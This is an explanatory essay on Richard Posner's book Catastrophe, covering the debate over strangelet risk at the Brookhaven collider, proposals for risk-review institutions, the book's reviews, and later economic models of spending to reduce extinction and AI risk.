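The teams had described their results in reassuring terms. Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent replied that their bound showed only that the collider would probably not destroy the Earth early in that period, and did not rule out a high chance that it would do so eventually. The first Brookhaven report had called its bound, which Kent read as 1 in 5,000 over ten years, "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the team withdrew such descriptions and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. As far as Kent knew, nobody asked the government to approve the collider again on the basis of the revised report.

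To find a better standard, Kent looked at British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly chance of an accident that kills about five people below one in a million. Applying the same standard to the whole world population gives a limit of about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers it to 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>. These limits are far stricter than any Posner's method would support, since at a risk of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> his expected loss from the collider would be 60 cents a year.

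Kent conceded that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit, but insisted that supporters should then argue that the risk was worth taking, not that it was negligible. He also set aside the theoretical case for safety, which he said in a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), was unaffected by the flaws in the cosmic-ray evidence. His argument is therefore a strong objection to relying on the empirical bounds, but it gives little reason to think the collider was dangerous.

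### What happened at the collider

The collider ran from 2000 until February 2026, when Brookhaven closed it to make way for a machine that will collide electrons with nuclei. It produced the plasma it was built to study, made of free quarks and gluons at about 4 trillion degrees. It is not known to have produced any strangelets.

The Earth's survival is weak evidence against Posner's probability, since the planet would almost certainly have survived 25 years at that probability too. The collision data are more informative. In a blog post, *Richard and Me* (2006), a scientist who worked on the collider complained that Posner relied on papers written before it had produced any results. The matter the collider created blew apart almost immediately, and it had a smaller surplus of ordinary nuclear particles than the matter in earlier experiments. Both findings made strangelets less likely, and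 a dedicated search for them found none.

The legal scholar Eric Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, found that Brookhaven had upgraded the collider and extended its programme without a new safety assessment. The original risk bounds assumed the collider would run for ten years.

### Who should judge the risk?

Posner worried that the four physicists on Brookhaven's panel had strong reasons to want the experiments to go ahead. He cited the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero's proposal for two teams, a "blue team" that would try to assess the risk objectively and a "red team" that would do its best to prove that the experiment was dangerous.

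Kapusta defended the panel. As far as he knew, its two experimentalists had never worked in the same collaboration, and its two theorists had not written a paper together before the report. He added that physicists enjoy finding mistakes in each other's work. These points are a good answer to the charge that friends had protected one another, but they don't address Posner's worry, which was about an interest the whole field shared. Kapusta did see why a lawyer would want two sides, and he noted that the CERN team had found the gap in the lunar argument. That shows the value of criticism from outside the panel, although CERN was hardly neutral, since it was planning similar experiments.

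Johnson gives more reason for concern. In an interview, one panel member called the safety question "absurd" and said the director had to take it seriously because ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation. Johnson also describes NASA's Cassini spacecraft, which flew past Earth in 1999 carrying plutonium. NASA had put the chance of an accidental re-entry below one in a million and given almost no weight to software or navigation errors. Weeks after Cassini passed safely, NASA lost another spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

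Posner proposed a federal catastrophic-risk review board. He suggested that Congress consider requiring all research projects in certain fields, such as nanotechnology and high-energy physics, to go before the board, which would forbid any that created "an undue risk to human survival". The agency that wanted to run an experiment would then no longer be the one judging it. But the board would still need experts, and most people who understand heavy-ion collisions work on them. Calogero's red team deals with that problem more directly by giving some of those experts the job of finding fault.

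Johnson would give the decision to the courts, which could hear both sides, but at present courts can rarely take such cases. The federal government is immune from most lawsuits, and the main law that waives this immunity for injuries doesn't cover an agency's policy judgments or let a court stop an activity in advance. Damages would be useless if the world had already ended. Posner saw a different obstacle in how few lawyers and judges are comfortable with science. He wanted law schools to train a "nontrivial number" who were. Kapusta liked the idea but observed that the few law students with scientific backgrounds usually go into patent law because it pays better.

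Parson doubted that better experts or better numbers could settle the matter. Closing the collider would mean giving up a kind of knowledge because seeking it carries a tiny risk to everyone. Some people would see that as mature restraint and others as a return to superstition, but one decision has to apply to all of them. That decision is about what kind of society people want, a question Parson thought Posner's calculation helped to frame but did nothing to answer.

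### Remedies for the other risks

Posner also wanted powerful new international organisations to enforce environmental agreements and coordinate investigations of possible bioterrorists. Parson welcomed both proposals.

For climate change, Posner proposed a substantial tax on greenhouse-gas emissions. He expected it to cause little economic waste at first, because people and firms can't quickly change how they use energy, and to give companies a strong reason to develop cleaner technology over the following decades. Parson thought this approximately right but too vague to be useful. Posner gave no rate or timetable, and he ignored existing estimates that holding carbon dioxide at about twice its pre-industrial level would cost from a few tenths of a percent to a few percent of future output.

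Posner's most contentious proposals were about bioterrorism. He favoured tighter control over who may do dangerous research and what they may publish, more police powers, and some limits on civil liberties. He thought defenders of those liberties exaggerated the harm such limits would do. Parson agreed that some restrictions might be justified, partly because a catastrophic attack would lead to much harsher ones, and that scientists who demand complete freedom have a stake in it. But he found Posner's treatment one-sided, since security agencies had not shown that they could be trusted to respect liberty either. The agencies would also have to keep some of the evidence secret, and Parson saw no obvious way to design a process that was both secret and fair.

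In a libertarian review for Mises Daily, Huebert rejected Posner's whole approach. He argued that the state had created many of these dangers and should have its interventions repealed, not be given more power to abuse. The collider is his best example, because the US government owns it. His argument does not help with asteroids, which no government created, or with a private group that engineers a virus.

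### Does such a board exist?

Congress never created Posner's board. In 2022 the legal scholar Michael Livermore proposed a less drastic step, which was to review catastrophic risk within the existing system for reviewing US regulations. Federal agencies already have to analyse the costs and benefits of their major rules, and the White House checks their work. Livermore's plan could therefore use existing offices and practices, while Posner's needs a new institution with the power to ban research. But a review confined to rules would have missed the Brookhaven case, because starting up a collider is not a regulation. Johnson shows that administrative law has detailed requirements for how agencies make rules and almost none for the experiments they run themselves.

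The United States has adopted parts of the idea. A law passed in 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risks, including those from new technologies, but it gives the department no power to stop an experiment. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories, but only those that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. As of 2026, no federal body has the authority Posner wanted, which was to examine research across fields and forbid a project because it might end human life.

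## How was the book received, and what did economists build on it?

Reviewers mostly accepted Posner's warning but distrusted his numbers. Later economists cited the book as an early argument for spending more to prevent extinction, but they used other methods to work out how much to spend.

### The reviews

The philosopher Peter Singer criticized the book on several points in *The New York Times Book Review*. The Complete Review, a website that excerpts book reviews, quotes him as saying that the proposals seemed designed to irritate everyone, that the last chapter was repetitive, and that two pages on punishing computer hackers did not belong in a book about catastrophes. Singer still wanted readers to take the message seriously, writing, "We ignore it at (a small risk of) our (very great) peril."

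Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who writes on nuclear terrorism, wrote in *The Washington Post* that cost-benefit analysis was useful but of limited help with dangers of this kind. Posner knew about the theoretical difficulties, but Allison was not persuaded by the "heroic but arbitrary assumptions" he used to get around them. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz was struck that Posner drew such confident conclusions from so much speculative number crunching. The Complete Review gave the book a B-minus and thought a journal article would have been enough.

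Allison's criticism fits the collider better than the 2-kilometre asteroid. Posner's figures for the asteroid would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for spending at the time to look adequate.

Other critics objected to cost-benefit analysis itself. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) quoted a review that called Posner "addicted to the rule of experts" and argued that only political negotiation can resolve differences in how people see risk. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling also reviewed the book. *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), from the advocacy group Center for Effective Government, recommended her article and noted that Posner urged immediate action on climate while remaining committed to cost-benefit analysis in principle.

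Parson gave the most careful verdict. He was persuaded that the risks are real, that they get too little attention and that governments should do more about them, but not that one framework suits them all. He called Posner's version "a sketch so rough as to be nearly useless". His technical objections explain part of that judgment, but he also asked whether a better analyst could have made the framework work.

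Parson thought cost-benefit analysis could be used for asteroids and climate change, where the main question is how to buy safety at a reasonable price. He doubted it could be used for the particle collider and bioterrorism, because people's willingness to pay is a poor measure of how much knowledge, privacy and liberty matter. He also questioned the focus on worst cases. For climate change and bioterrorism, moderate disasters might account for more of the expected loss than the most extreme ones, because they are much more likely.

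### Who cites the book, and for what?

Economists have cited *Catastrophe* for several things. Martin and Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2014) recommends it in a footnote to "readers with limited imaginations" who want more examples of possible disasters, and mentions Posner's argument that society neglects them. Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective* cites it for the claim that many ways of reducing such risks would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

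Two other works are closer to Posner's project. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, call the book "one precedent" for their cost-benefit analysis. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, says Posner and the health economist Jason Matheny earlier used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a lot to avoid extinction. Both works value a life at millions of dollars, as US agencies do, rather than at Posner's reduced figure of $50,000.

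### Counting future generations

*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing an asteroid impact large enough to kill everyone. In the introduction, which appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, Matheny credits Posner with reviewing several catastrophic risks and the failure of policy to deal with them. Matheny searched two large economics and social science databases and found almost nothing on the cost-effectiveness of reducing extinction risk.

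A cost-effectiveness study divides the cost of a measure by the lives or years of life it is expected to save, so it doesn't need to put a price on a life. Posner had only doubled the present population, and Matheny's estimate of the benefit is enormously larger because it counts the value of all future human lives.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses a similar approach and shows how much the result depends on whether future generations count. It assumes that spending $250 billion would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 percent, and that extinction would prevent 10<sup>16</sup> years of life, equivalent to a population of 10 billion on Earth for a million years. If the chance of extinction this century is 1 in 2,000, the spending saves an expected 50 billion years of life, at $5 per year of life. If only the 8 billion people now alive count,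 and each has 40 years left, the cost rises to about $156,000 per year of life.

Shulman and Thornley object to how Matheny used such results. Governments limit how much they will pay to save a year of life, using rules of thumb that roughly reflect what people will pay for their own safety. Matheny counted distant generations and then compared the result with these limits. Shulman and Thornley argue that if governments funded everything that passed this test, they would spend far more than most voters would accept. They cite Posner and Bostrom for the related point that giving great weight to future people can justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

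Their own calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and counts only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over a decade. On those figures, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

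They propose a package of vaccines, protective equipment, monitoring for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would reduce the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points:

- This would save an expected 181,500 American lives.
- At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, that comes to $646 billion.

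About 80 percent of the benefit goes to people already alive, so the package would be worth its cost even to a public that didn't care about later generations. The paper considers a reduction of 0.5 points more likely. With that figure, a standard value of life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

This improves on Posner's method because it compares the cost of particular measures with the risk they would remove. The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The paper defends this figure by imagining a large set of worlds that match what is known about ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. It calls that a low bar, but the claim is a judgment rather than a measurement. On the paper's cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at a reduction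 of about 0.06 points, which leaves only a modest margin.

The case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year. That is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost.

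### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

Posner analysed each of his four risks separately. Martin and Pindyck show that this can give the wrong answer when the precautions are expensive. Even if averting each of five catastrophes is worth more than it costs, society may do better to avert only three.

They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by the largest share of consumption that people would give up forever to eliminate it. If people are sufficiently averse to risk, each threat makes it more valuable to avert the others, because it makes people poorer on average in the future and a loss hurts more when people are poor. Removing one threat therefore reduces the benefit of removing the next. Paying for each precaution also leaves people with less to spend, so every further sacrifice hurts more.

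A simple case of their model shows the effect. Suppose there are five identical threats. With all five present, people would give up 20 percent of consumption to remove any one of them, and doing so costs 14 percent. Suppose also that an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Then removing *n* threats has the same effect on welfare as multiplying everyone's consumption by

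(1 + 0.25n) × 0.86^n.

The first factor is the benefit and the second is the cost. (The 0.25 is 0.20 divided by 0.80.) The benefits add up while the costs compound, which gives these results:

| Threats removed | Equivalent permanent gain in consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 10.9% |
| 3 | 11.3% |
| 4 | 9.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |

Each of the five projects passes the test on its own, but adding the fourth and fifth makes people worse off. Martin and Pindyck also describe a stranger case with three threats. Averting the first offers by far the largest gain over its cost and would be the right choice if society could avert only one, yet the best policy is to avert only the other two.

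Martin and Pindyck accept the ordinary rule when projects are few and small compared with the economy, so none of this affects a $4 million asteroid survey. Their result matters for proposals to spend several percent of national income on a single danger, as Jones recommends for AI.

### How much should society spend on AI risk?

Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that AI will arrive and may kill everyone once, at the end of a period of about ten years. People can consume less during that period and spend the difference on reducing the risk. At the best level of spending,

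spending ÷ consumption = elasticity of risk × risk × value of life,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. For a quick estimate, Jones takes a risk of 1 percent and an elasticity of 0.01, so that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level. The result is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

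This is Parson's corrected version of Posner's rule, E = aPL, with both sides divided by consumption. It includes the elasticity Posner left out, so it accounts for whether more money would help.

The full model makes the elasticity depend on how much society has already spent. In the baseline, half of the 1 percent risk is avoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The answer is much higher than 1.8 percent mainly because the elasticity at that level of spending is 0.275 instead of 0.01. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

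| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) | Elasticity at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.275 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.207 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0.268 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.058 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0.074 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.277 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.234 |

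Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the inputs drawn at random, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, zero spending would be best if spending were one-fifth as effective.

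The later version, Jones's chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, keeps the same main conclusion. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts Jones's minimum of 1 percent of GDP at more than $310 billion a year for the United States.

### Does the AI calculation hold up?

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. A year's GDP is about $85,000 per person, and Jones assumes that spending it would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Yet optimal spending in the model is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

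The model treats time inconsistently. It makes the spending ten times as effective because it lasts ten years, but counts the lost consumption as if it lasted only one year. Correcting this has the same effect on the baseline as dividing the risk by ten. The recommended 15.8 percent of GDP is then right for an initial risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent. At the 1 percent risk Jones assumed, the best amount is zero.

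Very large spending could still be justified. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though those estimates weren't limited to the next decade. But the baseline doesn't support the claim that even a 1 percent risk justifies spending several percent of GDP a year.

The quick estimate has the same problem. An elasticity of 0.01 and a 1 percent risk justify spending $1,000 per person in total, or 1.8 percent of one year's consumption, but Jones spreads the risk over two decades, so it comes to $50 per person a year. For the United States this would be about $16 billion a year, still far more than the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI over a decade.

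The two works also differ widely on how much spending can reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley assume a rate at which $1 trillion spent on their package would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. In Jones's baseline, the same reduction takes a year's GDP, nearly $30 trillion. Shulman and Thornley's package covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a thirtyfold difference is enough to determine whether the spending is worthwhile.

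In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York praised the paper as bold and transparent. Lashkari pointed to "huge uncertainty" about its parameters but urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. The economist Joshua Gans was more sceptical about the danger itself in *i think we will be ok*, as the title suggests.

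The timing is also uncertain. Posner set dangerous machine intelligence aside because he thought it was decades away, while Jones assumes ten years in his baseline and five to twenty in his simulations. If the danger is five years away, the best yearly spending in his model rises slightly, to 16.9 percent of GDP.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's central point that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger from AI, but notes that Jones doesn't specify who would pay. Jones's model has a single decision-maker who pays all the costs and receives all the benefits. Chevalier suggests that each national government could act for its own citizens, but a country that paid for AI safety would also protect everyone else, as with Posner's asteroid defence.

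Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that choose between speed and safety in a race to build artificial general intelligence. When the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on the size of the market. If some public money for safety ended up adding to the firms' general resources, it could increase that risk, in which case the elasticity in Jones's formula would be negative.
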